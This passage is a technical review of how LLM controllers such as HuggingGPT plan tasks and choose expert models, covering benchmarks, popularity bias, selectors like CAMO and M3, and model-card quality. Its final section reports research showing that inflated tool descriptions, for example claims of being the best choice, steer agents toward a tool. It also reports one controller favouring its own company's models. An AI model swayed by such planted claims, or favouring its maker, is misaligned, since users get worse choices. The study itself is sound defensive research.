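| Qwen3-235B | 82.4% | 58.6% | 34.2% | Hao and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 98.7% | 87.9% | 77.4% | You and colleagues |

Accuracy in the last row isn't strictly comparable, because You et al. also checked the inputs and used a language model to help decide what was correct.

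Qwen3-235B, from mid-2025, barely improved on the GPT-4 of 2023. It would be easy to conclude that planning had stalled, but the last row points to another explanation. A much smaller model nearly solved the task score after training on the same kind of examples, so much of what the untrained models lacked was probably familiarity with how TaskBench's reference plans look. (Whether such training makes a better controller in general is a matter for a later section.)

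TaskBench also marks down plans that users would accept. Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *DiG-Plan* that a request may have several valid plans, but TaskBench accepts only one. For example, a controller asked what animal is in a picture could reasonably use classification or visual question answering, but it gets full marks only if it chooses the one in the reference plan.

Li and Zhang also blame the way language models write plans from left to right, which lets a poor first choice limit everything after it. They replaced the first step with a diffusion language model, which drafts the whole set of tools and then revises it. This raised the task F1 on TaskBench from 0.66 to about 0.73. Their toy experiment showed a larger gap, but that result is less convincing. Over ten attempts, the revising model found 94% of the right tools and the left-to-right model found 32%, but the left-to-right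 model's best attempt scored exactly the same as its first, as if it had given the same answer ten times.

Researchers were still using TaskBench's scores in October 2026. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses them mainly to evaluate small open models such as CodeLlama, which dates from 2023. Other benchmarks are more informative for stronger models.

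### Newer models on newer tests

In the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.0% with one step, 81.3% with two and 63.7% with three. GPT-4o scored 59.0% with two steps and 40.0% with three. Newer models have clearly improved, but scores still fall as plans get longer. If Claude's 87.0% applied independently to each step, the $s^n$ rule would give 76% for two steps and 66% for three, fairly close to the measured scores.

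*MCPAgentBench* (2025) tests models on tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score for completing tasks, 71.6, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 66.0. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the lowest, 48.1, so a recent, generally capable model isn't necessarily a good controller.

A model can score well on the individual steps of a job and still fail to complete it. In the hotel-booking part of *T1-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 96.7% for choosing tool calls and 85.1% for their inputs. But it completed only 20% of the tasks at least once in several attempts, and only 8% in every attempt. A language-model judge rated its helpfulness at 4.91 out of 5. This is a good reason to distrust both F1 scores and model judges when the user needs the entire job done.

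### Planning in advance or step by step

Shen and colleagues suggested that HuggingGPT, which plans in advance, and AutoGPT, which plans step by step, could each use ideas from the other, but they did not test the two approaches against each other. Later researchers have tested some of the trade-offs.

#### Number of calls

*Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) measured several designs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. ReAct, a common design in which the language model alternates between reasoning and acting, averaged 6.81 calls to the language model per problem. A design that planned first and then carried out the steps averaged 5.13. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% for ReAct and 92.3% for the design that planned first.

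Planning in advance saved about a quarter of the calls. It didn't save more because each planned step still needed its own call, much as HuggingGPT needs a call to choose each model. Having the model reason through the problem in a single call did slightly better than either design, at 93.2%, and used less than a sixth as many tokens as the plan-first design. These problems didn't need splitting. The next section returns to controllers that split simple questions needlessly.

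Working step by step also takes more computation than the number of calls suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that every ReAct call includes the entire history so far. Over ten steps, the controller processes $0 + 1 + \dots + 9 = 45$ earlier results, while an executor that received only the previous result would process nine.

Advance planning also has a speed advantage, because the software can determine from the start which tasks can run in parallel. Stepwise controllers can recover some of that speed by issuing several calls in one step. In *MCPAgentBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so wherever it could and had the best score for time efficiency.

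#### Quality of the plans

Hao and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, with the same models and the same requests. Besides TaskBench they used UltraTool, a benchmark with a larger set of tools. The table gives the percentage of plans that matched the reference exactly:

| Requests | GPT-4o, in advance | GPT-4o, stepwise | Qwen3, in advance | Qwen3, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 34.2 | 31.8 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
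| Multimedia | 49.6 | 48.8 | 53.4 | 42.2 |
| Daily life | 72.8 | 45.2 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| UltraTool | 36.8 | 32.4 | 31.2 | 24.2 |

Planning in advance beat step-by-step planning in seven of the eight comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. But the test scored finished plans against references, without results from real tool calls. Step-by-step planning is useful mainly because the controller can react to those results, so in this test it had its drawbacks without its main benefit. The comparison still suggests that a controller should take the whole task into account before choosing the first step.

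You and colleagues found something similar with their trained model, which first outlines the kinds of tool it needs and then fills in the actual calls. Removing the outline lowered accuracy on the Hugging Face requests only from 77.4% to 75.6%, but on everyday services, whose tools the model had not seen in training, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 55.3%. The complete system's lead over other methods was largest for jobs with three or four calls and shrank for longer jobs, where errors had more chances to accumulate.

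#### Recovery and loops

Stepwise planning should do better when steps fail. Suppose the controller notices a failed step with probability $d$ and tries it once more, with the same chance of success as before. Each step then succeeds with probability

$$s' = s + (1-s)\,d\,s.$$

If $s$ is 0.9 and $d$ is 0.8, $s'$ is 0.972. The chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 75%, which would easily justify some extra calls.

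Retrying helps only if the second attempt has a real chance of success. If a tool fails because its input is wrong, calling it again with the same input will fail too. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to agent design, warns that ReAct agents easily get stuck repeating a failed action. Limiting retries stops the loop without fixing the input. An agent that follows a fixed plan avoids the loop, but it may continue with steps that no longer make sense.

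The controller also has to detect the error, and checking its own work may not be enough. When Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o review and revise its advance plans without outside help, the share of correct plans fell from 34.2% to 31.2% on the Hugging Face requests and from 72.8% to 48.2% on everyday services. When a small neural network flagged suspicious tasks and links for GPT-4o to check, the share on the Hugging Face requests rose to 43.8%. However, the network was trained on TaskBench's own reference plans, so part of the gain may again come from familiarity with the benchmark.

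Many current designs combine the two approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes systems that plan in advance and replan if a step fails, and others that plan the main steps in advance but work out the details of each one as they go. With either change, HuggingGPT's controller could request a new picture as soon as the object detector finds a dog where the girl should be.

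## Does the controller pick the right model?

The controller often picks a well-known model even when a better one is on its list. In tests of HuggingGPT's code, the controller gave almost every task of a given type to the same model, whatever the request. Selectors that use measured results do better, but some of the reported gains are smaller or less certain than they look.

Experts working with Shen and colleagues considered 84% of GPT-3.5's model choices rational, but a rational choice may not be the best one available. To check whether it is, researchers have to run the other candidate models on the same inputs and compare the results.

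### The Lancaster experiments

Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Lancaster University in *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems*. They ran HuggingGPT's released code with GPT-4o-mini as the controller and installed 26 vision models on one machine: five for captioning, nine for visual question answering, six for object detection and six for image generation.

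They sent the system 5,000 questions about pictures, 5,000 object-detection requests, and 1,000 requests each for captions and new images. For each request, they recorded the planned tasks, the chosen models and the energy used in joules (one joule is one watt for one second). They also measured the accuracy and energy use of each of the 26 models separately, which shows how much accuracy was lost or extra energy used when the controller chose one model over another.

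### Too many tasks for simple questions

Each question about a picture needed only one task, visual question answering. The controller planned at least two tasks for 99.2% of them. These were the four most common plans, along with the plan that would have been enough:

| Planned tasks | Share of questions | Average energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, visual question answering | 70% | 224 J | 62.5% |
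| Captioning, visual question answering, object detection | 17.5% | 581 J | 65.0% |
| Captioning, document question answering | 8.3% | 576 J | 22.0% |
| Visual question answering, image classification | 2.3% | 129 J | 76.8% |
| Visual question answering only | 0.3% | 65 J | 92.3% |

The controller also added a visual question to 99.2% of object detection requests, which roughly doubled the energy used, from 18.2 J to 37.5 J.

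A likely cause of the needless tasks is the worked example in HuggingGPT's planning prompt that splits a visual question into four tasks. Smirnova and colleagues did not test the system without that example, so their figures describe GPT-4o-mini with this prompt. A different prompt might produce far fewer of them.

Averaged over all the listed plans, answering a question used about 314 J, nearly five times as much as a plan with only the right task. Much of this energy probably went to loading models, because HuggingGPT's code loads and unloads a model for every request. The controller always chose the same question-answering model, and a full run of that model takes only 9 J once it is in memory. A system that keeps its models loaded would therefore waste less energy on an unnecessary task.

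#### Does splitting make the answers worse?

The evidence on accuracy is weaker because the 92.3% score comes from only about 15 of 5,000 questions (0.3%). The score matches 12 correct answers out of 13, and with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 99%. The sample was also not random, and the controller may have planned a single task for these questions because they were unusually simple.

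Among the other plans, accuracy did not fall steadily as tasks were added. The plan that added object detection to the most common plan was slightly more accurate, at 65.0% against 62.5%. The worst plan, at 22.0%, answered questions about photographs with a model for reading documents, so its low accuracy mostly reflects the wrong type of task.

Smirnova and colleagues suggest that the controller loses information when it merges several results into one reply. *SwarmBench* (2026) offers some indirect support. It tested ten language models as leaders of teams of agents, and a language-model judge consistently rated them lower at combining results than at splitting or assigning the work. But those agents did not return captions and bounding boxes, as HuggingGPT's expert models can, and nobody has checked how often merging spoils a correct answer in HuggingGPT.

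Needless calls are also common in newer models. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models called tools an average of 0.93 times on simple problems and only 0.05 to 0.15 times more on complex ones. Gemini 3 scored 11.49% lower with tools than without.

Telling the controller to plan fewer tasks, as the LangChain version of HuggingGPT does, may remove useful tasks along with unnecessary ones. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls on hard problems as well as easy ones. For each call avoided, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 17.3 points of accuracy on easy problems and 42.4 on hard ones. In the plan for the picture of the girl, a controller told to plan fewer tasks might drop the caption, which the speech model needs.

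### The most popular model wins

When the prompt listed each candidate's Hugging Face likes, the controller chose ViT-GPT2 for all 1,000 captioning requests. ViT-GPT2 had the most likes of the five captioning models (219), and the controller mentioned likes in 87% of its written reasons.

BLIP-base, which had 44 likes, would have been a better choice. Its captions scored 0.315 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.284 for ViT-GPT2. ROUGE-L measures how closely a text matches a reference, using the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The two models used almost the same energy, 12.5 J for BLIP-base and 12.7 J for ViT-GPT2.

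The controller also chose ViLT, which had 86 likes, for every visual question. ViLT scored 0.406, while a BLIP model made for the same task scored 0.526. The more accurate BLIP model used more than three times as much energy for the full run, 30.4 J compared with 9.0 J. Smirnova and colleagues, who give these figures in their appendix, describe the extra energy as small, but that is true only of the neural network's own computation (7.1 J for BLIP and 6.5 J for ViLT). Most users would probably accept another 21 J for a better answer, especially when the most common plan used 224 J.

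Language models favour popular options in other settings as well. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that 22 models answering multiple-choice questions tended to choose well-known options over correct but less familiar ones. HuggingGPT's selection prompt has the same multiple-choice format. (Whether popular models are in fact better across the Hub is a question for the next section.)

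#### Popularity or place in the list?

In an appendix to *Towards Robust Multi-Modal Reasoning via Model Selection* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues tested HuggingGPT's selection method on 100 questions about pictures, and the controller chose ViLT for all of them. The questions were of five types, such as comparing two objects or checking a fact about one. The prompt followed HuggingGPT's format and included the metadata and descriptions of seven models.

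Liu and colleagues concluded that the method does not really adapt the choice of model to the question. Their results support this but don't identify the cause. ViLT was first in the list of models, and there is no sign that the list was shuffled. The order could matter, because *BiasBusters* (2025) found that when seven language models chose between tools that did the same job, their choices depended on both a tool's position and its provider. Between 30% and 40% of the choices would have had to change for each tool to be chosen equally often, although larger models were less biased.

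The descriptions may also be part of the cause. If each one states only that the model answers questions about pictures, the controller has no basis for choosing one model to compare objects and another to check facts. Always choosing the same model would then be reasonable, provided it was a good one.

### When the popularity figures are missing

Smirnova and colleagues next removed the likes and downloads from the descriptions. The controller's favourites changed for two of the four types of task:

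| Task | With likes | Without likes |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | ViT-GPT2, 100% | BLIP-large, 97% |
| Object detection | DETR-50, 100% | DETR-101, 99.8% |
| Visual question answering | ViLT, 100% | ViLT, 100% |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 100% | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 99.6% |

GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have made the first two choices because of the likes. For the other two, something else was enough to lead it to the same choice, perhaps the order of the list or what it had learned about the models in training.

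The controller apparently drew on its training when it chose DETR-101. It wrote that the model's larger image-processing network, ResNet-101, generally performs better than ResNet-50, a claim that was not in the description. The choice was right in this case. In measurements by Smirnova and colleagues, DETR-101 scored 0.713 and DETR-50 scored 0.650, with almost the same energy for the network's computation. They still treat the controller's use of a claim from outside the description as evidence that its judgment is unreliable.

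For captions, preferring the larger version was a mistake. BLIP-large scored 0.286, well below BLIP-base's 0.315, and used more energy. The controller may have chosen by the same rule of thumb in both cases, that a bigger version of a model is better. This is often true, but the controller had no measurements to identify the exceptions.

The controller's written reasons sometimes did not distinguish between the candidates. For both DETR-101 and ViLT, it mentioned that the model was available locally and would therefore respond quickly, which was equally true of the other candidates on the machine.

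Better information might solve part of this problem. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), twelve language models acting as agents chose items such as products and hotels from different websites. They relied on preconceptions about a website when information about an item was missing, and supplying that information reduced the bias. Track records can help too. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), language models saw the past performance of two agents and bet on one. The more capable models were much more likely to bet on the more accurate agent.

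Smirnova and colleagues stopped using GPT-4o-mini to choose models. They did not report a test in which it chose again with the measured accuracy and energy added to each description, though that would have been a natural thing to try.

### Choosing by accuracy and energy

Their selector, called CAMO, is an ordinary program that uses a table of measurements. HuggingGPT's controller still plans the tasks and writes the reply, so CAMO does nothing about needless splitting. When a task needs a model, the program follows four steps:

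1. It keeps only the models for that type of task.
2. It removes any model whose average energy use exceeds the available budget. If none fits, it waits and tries again.
3. It removes any model that another remaining model beats on both accuracy and energy. The models left after this step form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
4. It chooses the most accurate model that remains.

The user sets an energy cap $C$ for each time slot. A separate program measures the graphics processor's energy use every tenth of a second and estimates how much the processor will use before the slot ends. The budget for new work is

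$$E_{\text{usable}} = \max\left(0,\; C - E_{\text{used}} - \bar P\, t_{\text{left}}\right),$$

where $E_{\text{used}}$ is the energy already used in the slot, $\bar P$ is a running average of power that gives more weight to recent readings, and $t_{\text{left}}$ is the time left.

The third step never changes the accuracy of the chosen model. No model can beat the most accurate one on both measures, so that model always passes the third step and is chosen in the fourth. In effect, CAMO picks the most accurate model that fits the budget. Smirnova and colleagues report that all of CAMO's choices were on the Pareto frontier, compared with 72.3% of the controller's, but the procedure guarantees CAMO's result.

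#### How much better were the choices?

The final comparison used 100 requests for each type of task, with the models kept in memory. The table gives the quality score and the energy per run. "Accuracy" here means ROUGE-L for captions and questions, a standard score for object detection, and an image-text matching score for image generation.

| Task | Controller with likes | Controller without likes | CAMO | Energy cap |
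|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual questions | 40.6%, 6.5 J | 40.6%, 6.5 J | 52.5%, 7.1 J | 100 J |
| Captions | 28.6%, 17.6 J | 28.7%, 19.1 J | 31.5%, 12.5 J | 100 J |
| Object detection | 65.0%, 7.0 J | 71.1%, 7.2 J | 70.0%, 6.6 J | 100 J |
| Object detection | 65.0%, 7.0 J | 71.1%, 7.2 J | 71.3%, 7.2 J | 150 J |
| Image generation | 34.2%, 193 J | 34.2%, 193 J | 35.1%, 432 J | 600 J |

The largest gain, about 12 points, was on visual questions. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (33.9% to 47.3% for the controller and 45.7% to 59.3% for CAMO), but this doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the interval for the gain is about 2 to 21 points. CAMO's choice was probably better, but 100 questions are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

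On object detection, CAMO barely improved on the controller when likes were hidden. With a 150 J cap it was ahead by 0.15 points, and with a 100 J cap it was slightly less accurate but used less energy. Hiding the likes produced almost all the improvement on this task. For image generation, CAMO gained 0.9 points by using more than twice the energy. With a 400 J cap it chose the same model as the controller.

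These scores also appear to come from the earlier measurements, not from the replies that users would have received. The controller's 40.62% and 6.50 J on visual questions are exactly ViLT's measured accuracy and energy, and its object detection results match DETR-50's. If so, the comparison shows which method chose models with better average scores. CAMO uses those same scores to choose models, so it had a large built-in advantage. Whether its choices lead to better final replies remains untested.

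The efficiency claims depend on which energy figure is used. Smirnova and colleagues report that CAMO raised accuracy per joule by 18.4% on visual questions, counting only the energy used by the network's computation. With the full-run energy from their appendix, BLIP gets about 1.7 percentage points of accuracy per joule and ViLT about 4.5, so the less accurate model is more efficient.

A higher energy cap can also make CAMO wasteful. When the cap for captions rose from 100 J to 150 J, accuracy rose from 31.50% to 31.55%, while energy per run rose from 12.5 J to 21.7 J. The higher cap sometimes let CAMO choose BLIP2-6.7B, which was slightly more accurate than BLIP-base but used almost nine times the energy. A rule against using much more energy for a tiny gain in accuracy would avoid this.

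#### Saving time, and its price

The saving in time is much clearer. Over 10,000 selections, the controller averaged 4.51 seconds and 2,081 tokens per selection, while CAMO averaged 7.2 milliseconds and used no tokens. The plan for the picture of the girl needs four selections, which would take the controller about 18 seconds in a row and CAMO about 29 milliseconds.

This speed requires someone to run every model in advance on examples with known answers, for every type of task, and to repeat the measurements when the models or the hardware change. That is practical for 26 models but not for the nearly three million on the Hub. The accuracy figures are also averages, so CAMO cannot choose one model for a blurry photograph and another for a sharp one.

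Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026), in *HugSelect*, tried a method that works for far more models. They collected metadata, descriptions and user comments for 71,274 models on Hugging Face, then used them to score each model on features and qualities the user might want. The overall score is a weighted sum,

$$S(m) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(m),$$

where $s_i(m)$ is model $m$'s score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight the user gives that criterion. The user can see how much each criterion contributed, which is more informative than a reason written by a language model.

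HugSelect did about as well as four commercial language-model systems on 44 selection problems. Its top ten included 61% of the reference models, or 91% if another model from the same family counts. But the reference models were ones that researchers had used in published papers, so the test measures how well each system predicts researchers' choices, which may favour popular models.

### Choosing models for several steps together

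CAMO, like HuggingGPT, chooses a model for each task separately, which can go wrong when one model works on another's output. For example, to answer "Is the surfer that looks wet wearing a wetsuit?", a system might use one model to find the surfer, crop the picture, and use a second model to answer a question about the cropped picture. Suppose detector A crops tightly and detector B leaves a wide margin. If one answering model works best on close-ups and another needs the surroundings, the right answering model depends on which detector the system used.

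Liu and colleagues built a dataset called MS-GQA to study this problem. They gave the program-writing system VisProg a choice of ten models for finding objects and seven for answering questions, for a total of 70 combinations. They ran every combination on 10,000 questions and recorded whether each one succeeded. They then removed the questions for which the language model had written a faulty program, which left 8,426.

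They then trained a small neural network, M3, to predict which combination would work. M3 represents the plan as a graph. The starting point holds information about the picture and the question, and every other point is a step, with a list of numbers representing the model assigned to it. M3 passes information along the links between steps and gives the whole combination a score $s_j$. It scores all 70 combinations this way and picks the one with the highest score.

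During training, M3 adjusts itself to reduce the quantity

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\,\text{fails}} e^{s_j}\Big) + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\,\text{succeeds}} e^{-s_j}\Big).$$

The first term grows when a failing combination has a high score, and the second grows when a successful combination has a low score. So M3 learns to rank successful combinations above the others for each question.

The table gives the percentage of test questions for which the chosen combination succeeded:

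| Type of question | Random | Newest and largest | Best on average | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 45.4 | 58.6 | 51.1 | 59.5 |
| Choice between two options | 68.3 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| Comparison | 71.3 | 61.3 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| Checking a fact | 62.4 | 65.8 | 71.8 | 75.1 |
| Several conditions | 64.7 | 59.6 | 78.7 | 77.5 |
| All questions | 56.5 | 61.7 | 63.6 | 68.7 |

Choosing the newest and largest models worked less well than choosing at random on comparison questions and questions with several conditions. Liu and colleagues used this rule in place of HuggingGPT's download ranking because some of their models were not on Hugging Face. The substitute is rough, since the most downloaded models are often older and smaller. Still, the result shows that a plausible external sign of quality can lead a system to the wrong models for some kinds of question, even when it helps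 on average.

"Best on average" means always using the combination that succeeded most often in training. This rule came within about five points of M3 overall and was slightly ahead on two types of question, though those differences are within the variation between M3's training runs. Builders who have measured how well their models perform could get much of the benefit without training a selector.

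Using the links between steps seems to account for a modest part of M3's gain. A competing method that used the question and picture but not these links scored 66.0%. M3 scored 2.7 points higher, although the two methods also differ in other ways. Adding a written description of the plan to the competing method did not improve it.

M3 succeeded on 68.7% of questions. A perfect selector would reach 100%, because Liu and colleagues excluded questions that every combination got wrong (and those that every combination got right). The real room for improvement is probably smaller than the remaining 31 points, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer. Some of the 70 combinations will therefore be right by luck, and no selector can reliably predict which ones.

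M3 adds only 0.09 seconds to tasks that take 0.62 seconds, but it needs a lot of training data. With 80% of the training questions removed, its success rate fell to 64.7%, only about a percentage point above the best-on-average rule. Each new model would also multiply the number of combinations to run.

#### When separate choices are good enough

*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that builders can often choose the model for each step separately. One system in the paper finds a numbered problem in a long table and then solves it. In one example, the problem was "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right problem but judged 10.9 to be smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the wrong problem but could do the sum. With Claude finding the problem and Gemini solving it, the system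 correctly answered 49, and this combination got every test question right.

Their analysis gives two conditions under which choosing a model for each step separately produces the best overall combination. The ranking of models for a step must stay the same whichever models do the other steps, and a better model at one step must not make another step worse. The surfer example breaks the first condition. If both conditions held, building MS-GQA would take 17 tests instead of 70, because the ten detectors and seven answering models could be tested separately.

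Even then, judging each change by the final answer can mislead. If both steps fail, replacing the model for one of them leaves the answer wrong, so the replacement looks useless. A search that accepted only immediate improvements got stuck for this reason. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by having a language model grade each step's output. Across their systems, choosing different models for different steps raised accuracy by 5% to 70% compared with using one model throughout. But they chose the models once for each system, so the choice does not adapt to each request as M3's does.

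### Do newer controllers choose better?

The Lancaster controller, GPT-4o-mini, was a small model even when it was new. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from seven companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model was the controller on long tasks and could pass part of the work to any of the others. All 11 were general language models, so the test covers choosing among such models more than choosing a specialised image or speech model.

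The researchers first measured how often each model succeeded at tasks that needed seven skills, such as finding information or doing calculations. They then counted how often a controller delegated to the model with the best record for the skill in question:

| Information available to the controller | Best model chosen |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Profiles from companies' model cards and public leaderboards, in the prompt | 7.5% |
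| Summaries by two language-model judges, in the prompt | 15.5% |
| Measured success rates, in the prompt | 20.8% |
| Measured success rates, available on request | 29.5% |

Choosing at random among ten other models would be right about 10% of the time, so model names alone were of little use. Measured success rates helped, and they helped more when the controller had to look them up. The profiles most like HuggingGPT's descriptions did worst, although a single person compiled them.

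A wrong choice by this measure may not matter much. Some of the success rates come from only a few attempts (Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in nine of 11 attempts at following company policies), so the "best" model may not be better than the second best. The 29.5% is also based on only 122 delegations.

Some controllers favoured models from their own company. In 52 delegations, GPT-5.5 chose another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's other models less often than expected by chance.

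Better choices did not raise the average quality of the finished work, partly because the controllers seldom delegated. They did so at most 0.41 times per task on average, so most tasks did not depend on the choice. The effect also varied between controllers. On a set of research questions, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 40.6% to 57.1% when it could look up the measured success rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 4.5 points.

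## What happens when model descriptions are wrong or incomplete?

A wrong or incomplete description can lead the controller to choose the wrong expert model or overlook a good one, usually without any way to detect the mistake. A language model's choice also depends heavily on how the descriptions are worded and ordered, even when the tools are identical. This lowers accuracy only when some tools work better than others.

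In HuggingGPT, the descriptions mostly come from the expert models' developers. Shen and colleagues call them comprehensive and list the model's function, architecture, languages, domains and licence as typical contents, but not test results. The controller also cannot check a claim such as FLAN-T5 being "just better at everything" than T5.

### What the cards leave out

Many models have no card. *PTMPicker* (2025), which presents a search system for the Hub, started from 543,949 models and found a non-empty card for 253,561 of them, or 47%. Most of the models without cards are obscure. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports that 993 of the Hub's top 1,000 models had one. HuggingGPT considers only the most downloaded models for each task type, so blank cards should be rare among its candidates for common tasks. For a rare task type, the ten most downloaded models may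 include some that hardly anyone uses, and these are more likely to lack cards.

A model's card may contain little information. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 most downloaded Hugging Face models for sentiment analysis, which labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators each checked every card for 39 entries from Hugging Face's template, making about 78,000 judgments in total. They marked each entry as fully present, partly present or absent, and the majority decided. An entry counted as partly present if, for example, the reader had to find the training data in another section or in a linked paper.

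| Entry in the template | Cards with no information |
|---|---|
| Training settings | 59% |
| Training data | 68% |
| Training procedure | 85% |
| Intended direct use | 85% |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 96% |
| Uses the model is not suited to | 99% |

Kadasi and colleagues summarise this as about 80% of models lacking detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation. The 80% is probably closer to the average share of empty entries in a section, because 41% of cards give at least some of the training settings, so at most 59% can omit training entirely.

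The last two rows matter most for choosing a model. A controller often doesn't need the training settings, but it does need information about a model's weaknesses, which almost no card in this sample included.

Another fault in about 23% of the models was that their outputs had names like "Label0" and "Label1", with no explanation on the page of which one meant "positive". This would become a problem only after a HuggingGPT controller had chosen such a model. If the model returned "Label1, 0.93", the controller would have to guess what to tell the user.

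Cards can also be too similar to help the controller choose between models. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) notes that many have very similar text. One likely reason is that developers who adapt an existing model often extend its card instead of writing a new one. If two candidates have nearly the same description, the controller can distinguish them only by name, popularity and order in the list.

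### Are popular models better?

HuggingGPT's download ranking would make up for poor model cards if downloads were a good sign of quality. Kadasi and colleagues tested this by running the 500 sentiment models on tweets, product reviews, financial news and Reddit comments. They then compared each model's rank by popularity with its rank by F1 score using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they tend to run in opposite directions.

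| Test texts | Downloads, model as published | Likes, model as published | Downloads, after more training | Likes, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.270 | 0.164 | −0.089 | −0.143 |
| Product reviews | 0.255 | 0.136 | −0.125 | −0.177 |
| Financial news | 0.196 | 0.187 | −0.069 | −0.074 |
| Reddit comments | 0.266 | 0.136 | Not tested | Not tested |

The first three rows cover texts that were easy to classify. For the last two columns, Kadasi and colleagues first trained every model further on texts of the same kind. HuggingGPT runs models as published, so only the first two columns are relevant, and no correlation there is above 0.27. If the two measures jointly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.27 means that the more downloaded of two models is better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

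This does not prove that the top of the download ranking is bad. The first 100 models account for over 99.99% of downloads, so a difference in rank further down may reflect only a handful of downloads, which weakens the correlation. HuggingGPT takes its candidates from the top, where the ranking could be more informative.

The other feature is language. Kadasi and colleagues' main example of a popular model that does badly is `oliverguhr/german-sentiment-bert`, which ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by performance on easy tweets. Its low score reflects a mismatch between model and task, since the model is for German and the tweets are in English. A controller could avoid this mismatch by reading the model's name, but a program that ranks by downloads alone could not.

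#### Reported scores

Kadasi and colleagues also conclude that about 88% of developers overstate their models' performance. This figure covers at most 200 of the 500 models, because around 60% had no reported score. Almost no model card gave details of the test data, so the researchers compared each reported score with the model's score on other texts from a similar domain. The new score was lower in 88% of cases.

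The average reported F1 was 0.74, while the average on the Reddit comments was 0.41. Guessing among three equally common labels would score about 0.33. Some of the drop comes from the comments, since the human annotators often disagreed about them. Models also usually do worse on unfamiliar data, so there would be much the same gap if developers reported their scores honestly. "Overstate" is therefore too strong, but the reported scores are still a poor guide for a controller because its users will bring unfamiliar data too.

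#### What popular models' cards contain

A complete model card is a much better sign of popularity than of quality. Among the 500 sentiment models, the share of fully completed entries correlated at 0.62 with download rank but at most 0.23 with performance. Good documentation may attract users, or developers may put more work into documenting models that are already popular.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link across many kinds of model. The study analysed 66,909 models that were at least six months old, took up at least 300 MiB and had two or more likes, and compared the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the less popular group. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub.

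The two groups overlap a good deal. Ignoring ties, a model from the popular group has a longer card than one from the other group about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues did not measure how well the models work, so their results can't show whether a long card indicates a good model.

Much of the extra text in model descriptions is for human readers. A code example helps a programmer load the model but does little to help a controller decide whether the model suits a blurry photograph. HuggingGPT's demonstration program also cuts off long descriptions, so a long introduction can push a warning past the cutoff. In a sample of 18 popular model cards, 12 mentioned intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse.

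### One tool, two descriptions

To isolate the effect of wording, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested identical tools with different descriptions in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. For each of 258 requests that needed one tool, they gave the language model two copies of that tool, one with its original description and one with an edited version. They ran each request twice, swapping the order of the copies, and counted how often the model called each copy with correct inputs.

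The table shows how many correct uses the edited copy received for each correct use of the original:

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the best choice, with advice to use it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Longer text | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claim of many users | 1.2–1.3 | 1.0 |
| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
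| Several edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Only the usage example contains information that could help the model call the tool, but its effect is small, and unsupported claims were far more effective at getting a tool chosen. Reasoning before answering did not prevent this. In a wider comparison of ten models, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was the most sensitive to assertive claims, using the tools that had them about 17 times as often as their competitors. Someone who wanted to mislead a controller could exploit the same weakness.

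#### The effect of order

The order of the tools had a large effect even when their descriptions were identical. GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. These figures overlap because the model could call both. It used at least one correctly in 81.0% of cases, so it used only the second correctly in 0.8%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second tool correctly.

HuggingGPT's controller has to choose a single model, so it can't call a second one in case the first is a poor choice. If the candidates stay in order of downloads, the most popular model is also listed first, and the biases toward popularity and list position both favor it.

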